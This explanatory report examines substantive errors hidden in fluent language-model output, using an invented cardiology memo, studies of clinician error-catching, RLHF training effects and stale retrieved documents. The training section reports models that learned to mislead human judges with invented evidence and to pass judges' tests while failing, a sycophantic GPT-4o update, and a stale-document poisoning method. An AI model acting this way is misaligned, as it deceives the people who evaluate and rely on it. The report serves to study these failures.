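# Substantive errors in well-written language model output

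## Five kinds of error that good prose can conceal

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, perhaps thousands of times, until the answer ends. The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm works through an enormous body of human writing and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make the tokens people wrote more probable. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, people's ratings and problems with checkable solutions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this type.

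The result is prose that a careful professional might have written, but its content may be wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the training goal, because maximising the probability of the next token rewards coherence and plausibility ahead of factual accuracy. That describes the first stage of training better than the later ones, where developers do reward correct answers. Still, the same process produces both right and wrong answers, in similarly polished prose.

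Surface quality is how well a text reads and looks, including its grammar, tone, order, layout and apparent completeness. A substantive error is a fault or gap in the content that would change what a competent reader should believe or do. For example, a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is a substantive error that leaves the surface quality intact, while a misplaced comma is a surface fault. Substantive errors can be errors of commission, where the text contains something wrong, or errors of omission, where it leaves out something needed. Omissions are harder for readers to catch because there is no faulty sentence to notice.

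Research on these errors uses a few more terms. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, so a model working from training alone has no information about last month's rule change. Retrieval can supply the missing information by using software to fetch documents and give them to the model along with the question. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as databases or booking systems, as well as write text, so its omissions can affect what it does before anyone reads its output. A model judge is a language model that people use to grade or check a language model's output, usually because human experts are slow and expensive.

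### Telling the five apart

The table defines five kinds of substantive error that good prose can conceal. A term of art, in the second row, is a word or phrase with a fixed technical meaning in one field, which may differ from its everyday meaning. A constraint is a rule, permission, approval or disclosure that limits what an answer may recommend or an agent may do.

| Kind | Definition | Test |
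|---|---|---|
| Outdated fact | A statement, presented as current, that was once correct or in force and has since lost that standing. | Was there a date on which a specialist would have accepted it? |
| Misread term | A term of art taken in a sense that its field does not give it. | Would specialists reject that reading whatever the date? |
| Omitted constraint | A recommendation or action that leaves out a constraint on it. | Could every sentence be true, and a person still break a rule by following them? |
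| Overgeneralisation | A conclusion that covers more people, times or circumstances than its evidence does. | Does cutting the conclusion back to the cases studied repair it? |
| Gap in the reasoning | A conclusion that does not follow from the reasons offered for it, even for the cases those reasons concern. | Could the reasons all be true and the conclusion false for those very cases? |

An outdated fact differs from a misread term because it was once correct. Astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, so an older textbook that calls it the ninth planet was right when it was written. Astronomers also use "metal" for any element heavier than helium, so a writer who thinks a metal-rich star is made of iron has misunderstood the word, regardless of the article's age. A mistake about a rule can be an outdated fact, such as quoting last year's visa fee, or an omitted constraint, such as not telling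 a traveller about a visa requirement.

Overgeneralisations and gaps in the reasoning are harder to tell apart, because in both the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. If a trial in men shows that a drug lowers blood pressure, and someone summarises the result as applying to adults, the summary overgeneralises, and changing "adults" to "men" corrects it. If a shop changes its sign, sales rise, and the manager credits the sign, there is a gap in the reasoning. Limiting the claim to that shop and that month doesn't fix it, because the sign may have had no effect even there.

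The survey of earlier work by Oliveira and colleagues classifies errors differently, with categories that include factual, referential, semantic, logical and inferential errors. Some of these correspond to errors in the table. A semantic error, in which a model misinterprets meaning or context, includes the misread term, and an inferential error, an invalid conclusion from valid premises, is close to a gap in the reasoning. The survey has no separate category for an outdated fact or a permission that nobody mentioned, though in a hospital or a law firm these errors could easily be the most harmful.

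### Why looking up the source is not enough

Fabrication, often called hallucination, is invented content, such as a source that does not exist. Anyone can expose a made-up reference by trying to find it. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after roughly this kind of check. GPTZero, which sells detection software, examined the report's 45 citations in *Chasing the Hallucinations* and found five accurate, 28 with altered or invented details of a real source, and 12 too vague to match to anything. UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed the report's claims about them, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. Going Concern reported that KPMG promised to look into how the report came to be published, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the AI system and the extent of its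 use as unconfirmed.

The five kinds of error in the table can pass a look-up because they involve real material, such as a guideline that exists, a trial that took place, or a term that appears in the source. KPMG's report had some of these errors as well as garbled references. One citation for claims about AI agents leads to a Microsoft customer story about KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, in which the "agents" are people. Another passage featured an app from the French railway SNCF that, according to GPTZero, had been replaced by a newer one around 2022. Correcting every title and date in the reference list would not have fixed either mistake.

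Fabrication also seems to be in decline. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on an international expert assessment, lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common. Misreadings and omissions may not have declined at the same rate, and a system that retrieves a genuine document can still retrieve an outdated version of it.

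### A memo with one error of each kind

The memo below is invented, as are the hospital, calling firm and trial in it. Beta-blockers are real drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. "Preserved heart function" means that the heart still pumps normally after a heart attack.

> **To:** Cardiology ward leads
> **Subject:** Care after a heart attack
>
> From Monday, please follow these steps for every patient who leaves the ward after a heart attack.
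>
> Patients with preserved heart function should go home on a beta-blocker and stay on it indefinitely.
>
> A nurse will also telephone every patient three times in the month after discharge. A recent randomised trial found that these calls led to a statistically significant reduction in readmissions, and an effect this large justifies the extra work. All adult patients stand to benefit, so please leave no one out.
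>
> Aldermere Health will make the calls for us. Please email its coordinator the week's discharge list, with names, diagnoses and telephone numbers, by noon each Friday.
>
> In the six months after our pilot began, readmissions within 30 days fell from 18% to 14%, so the calls have already spared about one patient in 25 a second stay.

The outdated fact is the word "indefinitely" at the end of the sentence on beta-blockers. These drugs were long a standard treatment after a heart attack, and a cardiologist would once have accepted the word. By 2023, American guidance had changed. The American College of Cardiology's *2023 Multisociety Guideline for Managing Chronic Coronary Disease* (2023) recommends against long-term use to improve outcomes unless the patient has had a heart attack in the past year, has an ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber expels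 at each beat) of 50% or less, or has another main reason to take the drug. British guidance, as summarised by Primary Care Notebook, also uses a 12-month threshold. In a trial described in the American College of Cardiology's *Stopping Beta-Blockers After Heart Attack is Safe for Low-Risk Patients* (2026), stable, fairly low-risk patients who stopped after at least a year did no worse than those who continued.

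Whether such patients should start a beta-blocker at all is a separate, open question. The pooled analysis *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) covered 17,801 people from five trials. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1% of the beta-blocker group died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, against 8.3% of the group without the drugs, a difference that chance could easily explain. Chapman (2025), in *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI*, described a Danish and Norwegian trial that favored the drugs: 14.2% of patients on them died or had a major cardiac event, against 16.3% of the rest. That trial also included people with mildly reduced heart function, who did better on beta-blockers in a separate analysis, which may explain part of the disagreement.

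Guidance, like the evidence, is divided. Australian doctors are advised to consider withholding beta-blockers from patients with preserved heart function who have had their arteries reopened and are on the best other treatment, while American guidance on acute care from 2025 still endorses the drugs after a heart attack. Roten, Mounsey and Paulus (2026), in *Beta Blockers to Improve Post-MI Outcomes in Patients Without HF*, judged the evidence mixed and advised clinical teams to follow local recommendations. The question was still under debate in August 2026, at the European Society of Cardiology congress session *No more beta-blockers for post-myocardial infarction patients*. Deleting the memo's whole sentence as obsolete would therefore introduce a new error.

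"Statistically significant" is the misread term. Statisticians call a result significant when a difference at least that big would seldom arise by chance if the treatment did nothing. A significant difference can still be too small to matter. Suppose the invented trial had 20,000 patients in each group, with readmission rates of 15.0% without the calls and 14.2% with them. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 0.35 percentage points. The observed difference of 0.8 points is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, so it is significant at the usual 5% level. At that rate, the calls prevent one readmission for every 125 patients. A ward manager might well think that worthwhile, but it is wrong to call it "so large an effect".

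Suppose also that everyone in the trial was 75 or older. The trial then has no data on how much, if at all, the calls help a 50-year-old. The memo's promise to "all adult patients" is an overgeneralisation even if it turns out to be true, because the trial doesn't justify it.

The memo's instruction to email the discharge list contains no false statement, but it omits a legal condition. Under US health privacy law, a hospital may pass patient information to an outside firm that works on its behalf if it obtains satisfactory assurances, in a contract or other arrangement, that the firm will safeguard the information. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* quotes commentary on this rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Such a contract is substantial. For example, HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* includes a duty on the firm to open its internal practices,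 books and records on patient data to the department. The hospital may have signed a contract, but staff who follow the memo will send the list whether it did or not.

Readmissions did fall from 18% to 14% after the calls began, but they might have fallen anyway, perhaps because of a mild winter or because the pilot began at the end of an unusually bad half-year. The trial gives some reason to doubt that the calls explain the fall, since four percentage points is five times the drop they produced there. But a reader who has taken "significant" to mean "large" will think the two results agree, which makes the causal claim seem better supported than it is.

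The memo needs only small corrections. They replace "indefinitely" with "for the first year, and then review", "so large an effect" with "even a small effect", "all adult patients" with "patients aged 75 and over", and the last clause with "though we cannot yet credit the calls". They also add a request for the privacy officer to confirm the contract before anyone sends a list. The grammar, tone and layout stay the same, though the corrected memo sounds slightly less certain. Someone judging by surface quality, as evaluators increasingly did when the tasks in Oliveira and colleagues' study became denser, would have no reason to prefer it. A statistician reading line by line might question "so large", and a sceptic might question the "so" before the claim about the calls. The other three corrections depend on a guideline, a list of enrolment criteria and a contract, none of which is in the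 memo.

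## Whether good writing makes people check less

Nothing in the hospital memo's prose would prompt a ward manager to check it. Many people make a stronger claim, that good prose discourages checking. They argue that readers take fluent writing as a sign of accurate content, but that a language model's fluency is weak evidence of accuracy. If both premises are true, readers will check a model's fluent writing less, even though it needs as much checking as ever.

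Trusting good prose used to be reasonable. Someone who could write three clear pages on heart failure had usually spent years around the subject, and a lack of that experience tended to show within a paragraph or two. A language model can write three clear pages in seconds, whether or not the content is correct.

Trusting a text more doesn't necessarily mean checking it less. An accountant may believe that a colleague's figures are right and still go through them line by line because the job requires it. A doctor at the end of a night shift may have doubts about a draft and send it without checking it. Studies that ask people how accurate a text seems measure trust. To measure checking, researchers have to watch what people do or count the errors they let through.

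The ideal experiment would put the same error into a polished text and a clumsy one, randomly assign readers to one version, and count how many in each group found it. Few such experiments exist. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, lists the effect of fluent, confident language as a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. Most of the evidence addresses only one step at a time in the argument that good writing makes people check less.

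### Polish and accuracy come apart

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes an experiment at four German hospitals. Researchers had GPT-5 write scientific abstracts, half with accurate claims and half with false claims backed by plausible explanations. Twenty doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery rated four abstracts each. The false and true abstracts had nearly the same average scores for grammar (3.43 and 3.40) and structure (3.20 and 3.23), so the doctors could not have used the quality of the writing to tell them apart.

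The doctors may have done a little better when asked whether they would act on what they had read. They said yes in 31 of 40 readings of a true abstract and in 23 of 40 readings of a false one. The odds of a yes were about 2.5 times as high for a true abstract, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 6.73. With so few readings, the doctors may have had a fair ability to tell the two apart or none.

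This result is limited because GPT-5 wrote the falsehoods on request. A model that errs by accident might hedge more or contradict itself, which would give readers clues that the German doctors didn't have. Comparisons of ordinary output are therefore useful too. In one study covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, Kaur and colleagues asked health professionals to rate ten replies to patients written by GPT-3.5 and ten written by doctors. The model's replies scored significantly higher for readability and empathy, with no significant difference in accuracy.

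In another study, reviewers compared discharge summaries written by a model and by physicians for 100 hospital stays. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, the model's summaries were more concise, more coherent and more likely to contain errors, though the errors had little potential for harm. The reviewers' overall ratings and preferences did not differ. They may have let the better prose make up for the mistakes, or they may equally have judged the mistakes minor and sensibly given them little weight.

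Today's models write better and make fewer mistakes than those of 2020, so fluency and accuracy have risen together across generations of models. But readers seldom compare generations. They have one answer from one model, written about as well as the answer before it.

### What readers take as signs of accuracy

The German doctors gave higher marks for structure, precision and accuracy to the abstracts they would act on than to the ones they would not, but their marks for grammar did not differ. Good structure may have persuaded them, or they may have judged an abstract to be well organised because they already found its claim convincing.

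Oliveira and colleagues observed the process more closely, but with far fewer people. The three evaluators all belonged to the six-person research team. A manager gave the prompts to four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat) and removed the chatbots' names from the answers. Two analysts assessed the answers themselves, then reviewed the evaluators' scores and remarks. The first round had ten prompts about real events open to interpretation. The second had seven about everyday problems, such as a bus passenger's rights after a delay. The third had six prompts designed to mislead, several of which asked about things that do not exist.

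The evaluators answered separate questions about correctness, relevance, depth and other qualities, but they mixed these qualities up. In the first round they confused correctness with depth, consistency and bias, and in the second they confused it with whether an answer was up to date. When asked whether an answer was grounded in evidence, some judged how detailed it was instead. One evaluator marked down a clear and complete answer as "too brief". Evaluators tended to give answers with many references higher marks for credibility, but they did not consistently consider whether the references were genuine or relevant.

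Some of the errors the evaluators let through were fairly obvious. One prompt asked for a spring trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with travel possible only in mid-May. Le Chat suggested three blossom festivals that would be over by then, and mentioned only at the end that the trees would probably have finished flowering. In the last round, Gemini correctly stated that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported a problem, although they knew the purpose of the experiment.

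These are good descriptions of how careful people misjudge a text, but weak evidence of why. Oliveira and colleagues never varied the fluency of an answer. They also changed the tasks, the rating form and the number of prompts from round to round, so there are several possible explanations for their observation that evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks grew denser. Three colleagues from one research group may also have habits that other readers don't share.

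Experiments that deliberately alter the style of an answer test this more directly. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that people trusted a model's answers more when they included phrases such as "I am sure" or were longer, even when the longer answers were less accurate. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji collected answers that a model had deliberately written with factual errors, with the grammar of a language learner, or at too short a length. Evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than those that were too short or had bad grammar. This compares different kinds of flaws, so it does not show whether good grammar makes a given error harder to notice.

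Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, also from 2023, came nearest to the ideal test. They had models write answers that were more or less assertive and asked people to mark the errors. The raters were less likely to spot factual errors in the assertive answers. Assertiveness is only one part of good professional prose, and a model that rewrites an answer in a bolder tone may change its content too, so the errors were not strictly the same. Still, this is direct evidence that tone affects how many errors people find. (Language models share the weakness: they accepted false medical claims 46.1% of the time in the style of a doctor's letter and 8.9% of the time as Reddit posts, heise online's *Medical False Statements* reported.)

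Research on hard-to-read fonts gives a reason to doubt that rougher writing would make readers check more carefully, though a font is different from a prose style. In 2007 Alter and colleagues gave students puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? (Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five.) Students who saw the puzzles in a hard-to-read font did much better, apparently because the effort of reading made them stop and think. If so, text that is easy to read should make people think less. But in 2015 *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, by Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the difficult fonts slowed people down slightly but didn't make them any more likely to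 catch the mistake.

### When a document looks finished

Anthropic (2026) has the largest body of evidence on what people do, rather than how much they trust model output. Its AI Fluency Index covers 9,830 multi-turn conversations between users and its model Claude from one week in January 2026 (a footnote gives the year as 2025). Software recorded whether each conversation showed any of 11 habits that the company associates with skilled use, such as stating a goal clearly or checking a fact.

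In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. They also questioned the result less. They were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning.

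Anthropic offers three explanations. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished. They may care less about factual precision in these tasks, since someone designing a web page wants it to look right and work. Or they may check the product somewhere Anthropic cannot see, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Anthropic adds that its findings are correlations and that an unmeasured factor, such as task difficulty, could explain them.

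These figures are also hard to use as evidence about prose, because Claude writes fluently in ordinary chat too, so both groups of users were reading polished text. The comparison is between conversations and finished products, and it mixes documents with code. At most, it supports the claim that the look of finished work (a title, sections, a layout) discourages people from asking questions. That look is still a surface quality, but it has little to do with grammar or tone.

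Users with artifacts asked fewer questions even though they refined their work more often than other users, by 9.7 percentage points. Across the whole sample, users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who did not, and four times as likely to point out missing context. On that pattern, users with artifacts should have asked more questions, which makes the drop harder to dismiss. However, people who refine a document may be changing its colours and headings instead of attending to its content.

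### How many errors physicians let through

Doctors who review AI drafts are a harder test, because they know the subject and put their names on the result. In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a planted-error study, in which researchers put known errors into a text to see how many a reviewer finds. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

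In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each one, and only one physician fixed all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

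The physicians caught omissions and objective errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) noted in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The model judges in their own tests did far worse on omissions. Four drafts are too few to show whether physicians also find omissions harder to catch, and *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. But doctors answering a patient usually have some idea of what a good reply should include, which may give them something to compare the draft with.

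Biro and colleagues designed their study to test whether doctors catch errors in AI drafts, and it does that well. But it had no comparison group that read clumsier drafts, or the same errors in a colleague's writing, so it doesn't show how many of the missed errors the doctors would have caught in worse prose.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a more recent trial, in a children's emergency department, where the errors were the model's own. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis included 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

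Doctors caught 82% of one kind of error and 27% of the other, although both came from the same model, in the same type of document, and in presumably equally fluent prose. If fluency were the main reason errors go unnoticed, the two rates should be closer. The kind of error seems to matter a great deal, even allowing for the small numbers.

The difference might arise because an unsupported addition is a statement the doctor has never seen before, while a wrong expansion replaces something the doctor wrote. For example, "OM" in a child's notes can stand for otitis media, an ear infection, or osteomyelitis, a bone infection. The abbreviation looks as if it needs interpreting, but the full term looks settled. Polish may therefore have done some harm here by replacing a visible ambiguity with an error that is harder to notice. The harm was limited in this trial, since reviewers rated none of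 the discrepancies in the 117 final records for physicians as seriously consequential.

People can be good at catching errors that make the text read badly. *For the record* cites research on notes produced by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition software often substitutes a similar-sounding word that makes no sense in context, which readers tend to notice. The contrast with Biro's physicians fits the view that errors are harder to notice in good prose, but the comparison is loose because the documents, reviewers and kinds of mistake were different.

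### Checking is costly whatever the prose is like

A simpler explanation for most of these findings is that checking takes time and effort, and people skip it when they can. Psychologists had documented automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, long before language models could write well. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in medicine, attributes this bias to people's preference for whatever takes the least mental effort. In one study it describes, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

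People can be misled by a wrong suggestion even when it contains no prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with only a suggested category on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestion was right in the first ten cases, which built trust, and wrong in 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

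The choice to check can be set out as a sum. Let *p* be the chance that a text contains a serious error, *d* the chance that checking will find it, *L* the harm that finding it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Fluent prose affects this calculation only if it makes readers underestimate *p*. A reader who estimates *p* accurately may still decide that checking isn't worth it, or may want to check but lack the time.

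Medical Economics (2026) reported on a pilot of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In the pilot, 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors, so *p* is about 0.053. If checking finds a third of errors, as it did for Biro's physicians, a doctor must check an average of 57 notes to catch one serious error. In a simulation reported in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, so 57 notes would take more than four hours. This estimate is rough because it combines different studies, but it helps explain why attention slips. Doctors in the pilot signed nearly 15% of the notes without any edits, which is less alarming given how few notes contained serious errors.

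Dartmouth researchers studied 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors on an online portal, and compared AI drafts with real replies. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026) reports that editing the drafts may take doctors longer than writing a reply from scratch. If so, doctors can save time with the tool only by editing less than the drafts require. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload, complex tasks, short deadlines and trust in the system among the conditions that make automation bias more likely.

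Trust is on that list, so the two explanations can both be right, but they lead to different predictions. If polish makes readers check less, they should find more errors in a rougher version of the same text. If they check less because checking takes time and effort, the rougher version should make no difference, and they should find more errors when they have the source open beside the text and ten minutes to spare. Under the second explanation, clear prose might help, because it is easier to check. In the hospital memo, for example, a vaguer sentence about the size of the effect would have been harder to fault.

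There is currently more evidence that people skip checking because it takes effort than because the writing is polished. The case that polish also reduces checking rests mainly on the experiments with assertive and long answers, and on the plausible but untested idea that people are less likely to question text that looks finished. The size of any such effect is unknown.

### What missed errors do to training

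Missed errors can also affect how language models are trained, because developers use people's judgements in training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. If raters consistently make the same mistake, the reward model's scores will tend to reflect it, and the language model will be trained towards the answers that raters wrongly prefer.

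Suppose that answer A is correct and plainly written, while answer B is polished and contains an error. A rater who notices the error chooses A, and a rater who misses it chooses B. If raters notice the error a third of the time, B wins two thirds of the comparisons. Reward models commonly use a formula in which the chance that B beats A depends on the difference between their scores:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*B − *r*A))

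B's score must exceed A's by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, for B to win two thirds of the time. Training then pushes the language model towards answers like B. Hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't help, because a larger sample only measures the wrong preference more precisely. In this simple case, training would favour the correct answer only if the raters noticed the error more than half the time.

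In experiments, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that raters missed more errors in assertive answers. They concluded that people's preference scores give too little weight to factual accuracy. They also offered preliminary evidence that training on human feedback disproportionately increases the assertiveness of a model's answers. Such training could therefore make the model's mistakes harder to notice.

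In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs, without telling the models to deceive anyone. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs.

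On the reading questions, the models became more convincing by learning to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but false. Critics of polished prose have this kind of persuasion in mind. The programs, however, became harder to read, and they passed the tests that the human judges had written while still failing in other cases. Training reinforced whatever got past a person with only a few minutes to check, and for code that included being hard to follow. This supports the view that the underlying weakness is the effort that checking takes, and that good prose is one of several ways to exploit it.

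In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Tests with a small number of users had gone well, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Flattery is different from polish, but both can win approval without making an answer more accurate.

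The pressure is weaker in mathematics and programming, where developers can often reward a model for a proof that a checker accepts or a program that passes thorough tests, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the writing. There is no such checker for a memo about care after a heart attack. If the person rating the memo works quickly and looks nothing up, the model earns at least as much reward for the faulty version as for the corrected one.

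## Outdated facts stated as current

An outdated fact, like "indefinitely" in the hospital memo, is an error only because the text presents it as current. "Doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers indefinitely after a heart attack" would not be an error, because "used to" puts the practice in the past.

A reader who looks up an outdated claim may find real guidelines, textbooks and court opinions that support it, often with no notice that anything has changed.

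A language model can state an outdated fact, such as a rule that has since changed, for three reasons. Its training may predate the change and so cover only the old rule. Software may retrieve a superseded document and supply it to a model that would have answered correctly without it. Or the model may be given the new rule but apply only part of it, leaving part of the old rule in the answer.

### When training predates the change

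In medicine, at least, a language model's knowledge drops off gradually around its training cutoff. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, collected 3,411 sequences of guidelines in which an organisation had revised its own advice on a topic. They used language models to extract the differences and turn them into TempoMed-Bench, a test of 721 multiple-choice questions. The options are the current recommendation, the earlier one, two plausible recommendations that neither guideline makes, and "I don't know".

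One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, a fatty liver and blood sugar in the diabetic range. Under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline, she was not obese, because her BMI was below the threshold of 25. She has clinical obesity under the society's 2024 guideline, which asks doctors to confirm excess body fat with another measure, such as the waist, and then to look for resulting illness whatever the BMI.

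GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% of the time, and one of the two invented alternatives 2.9% of the time. The remaining answers were invalid or "I don't know". About 84% of the wrong recommendations it picked were therefore outdated ones, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the outdated share was 64%. Part of the difference may come from how easy the invented alternatives were to rule out. Still, as models get better at rejecting invented answers, a larger share of their remaining mistakes may be outdated facts.

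Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears less often in training data than established guidance, which other writers have had years to cite. A model can therefore give the old answer even when the guideline was revised before its cutoff.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found a similar pattern when comparing long-settled medical reversals with recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o both answered all the settled questions correctly, but Claude Opus 4.5 got 87% of the recent ones right and GPT-4o got 76%. The gap was statistically significant for 10 of the 12 models in the study. The two sets contained different questions, so the recent ones may also have been harder for other reasons.

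Models are also poor at identifying when a recommendation applied. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in their questions to ask for the earlier guideline's advice, models' accuracy was 25% to 54% of what it had been for current advice. In another test, they asked whether the guideline in force in each year from 2000 to 2026 supported a given statement. A consistently correct model would accept the old statement until the year of the revision and the new one afterwards. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern.

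This suggests that a model can present an old recommendation as current because it has learned the advice without reliably learning when it applied. The same weakness affects questions about the past. Someone reviewing whether a doctor acted properly in 2019 needs the 2019 guideline, and a model that always gives today's advice would wrongly apply it to 2019.

Developers can retrain a model on recent changes. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) describe one such change in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. The 2026 American guidance on inoperable, locally invasive thyroid cancer prioritises immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment, which made a previously routine radioactive iodine scan obsolete. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on questions drawn from current cancer guidelines, then tested whether it could determine how far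 a cancer had spread in 1,992 cases.

Training on questions that asked the model to match several similar patients to a shared list of answers raised its accuracy from 57.6% to 64.8%. Training on the same material as short-answer questions raised it to 62.7%. Giving the untrained model documents with each question raised it to about 60%. Retraining helped more than retrieval in this test, but the model still got more than a third of the cases wrong, and developers would need to train it again as the guidelines changed.

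### When retrieval brings back the old rule

Most systems use retrieval to stay current, because fetching a document takes much less computation than retraining a model. Guan and colleagues gave models two sets of biomedical search tools. GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set and fell to 76.6% with the other. The starting figure is higher than in their main test, which also reordered and relabelled the options. GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed. In one failure, the software found the right guideline on monitoring patients after treatment for a rare digestive tumour, but it also returned other documents, and the model answered wrongly. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflict between the sources.

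Ahmed and colleagues isolated the harm that a single outdated document can do, which they call stale-document poisoning. They assembled 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each reversal has a question, a current answer, a formerly correct answer, and two matching documents, one supporting each answer. The documents contain little more than a year and a recommendation.

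They first ask a model the question with no document. If it answers correctly, they ask again with the outdated document in the prompt. Let *E* be the set of questions the model answered correctly unaided. For each question *i* in that set, let *c*ᵢ be the current answer and *a*ᵢ the model's answer after it has seen the outdated document. The poisoning rate is

*P* = (1 / |*E*|) × Σ 1[*a*ᵢ ≠ *c*ᵢ],

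where the sum runs over the questions in *E*, and 1[*a*ᵢ ≠ *c*ᵢ] equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. In words, it is the share of questions answered correctly unaided that the model gets wrong after one outdated document. Questions that the model would have got wrong anyway don't count, so the rate measures only damage done by the document.

GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly on its own. When given an outdated document, it got 74 of those wrong, so *P* = 74/83, or about 89%. Ahmed and colleagues do not say which prompt they used for this result, but they present it with results from their "instructed" condition, so it probably came from that condition. The prompt in that condition introduced the document as the "most current" documentation and included the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation".

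A model that gives the outdated answer under those conditions is following its instructions on the basis of a false label, so the 89% is better read as a measure of instruction-following than of gullibility. The instruction is still realistic, since developers often tell models to rely on retrieved documents to keep them from inventing things, and this precaution can make outdated facts more likely.

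In the neutral condition, the prompt gives the document's year and recommendation and then asks the question, without the "most current" label or the instruction to follow the document. Ahmed and colleagues report that, on medical questions in this condition, the outdated document overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% from Qwen2.5-7B, both small models. Adding the instruction raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Adding only the label raised Qwen's rate to 61%, but the label made no detectable difference when the instruction was present.

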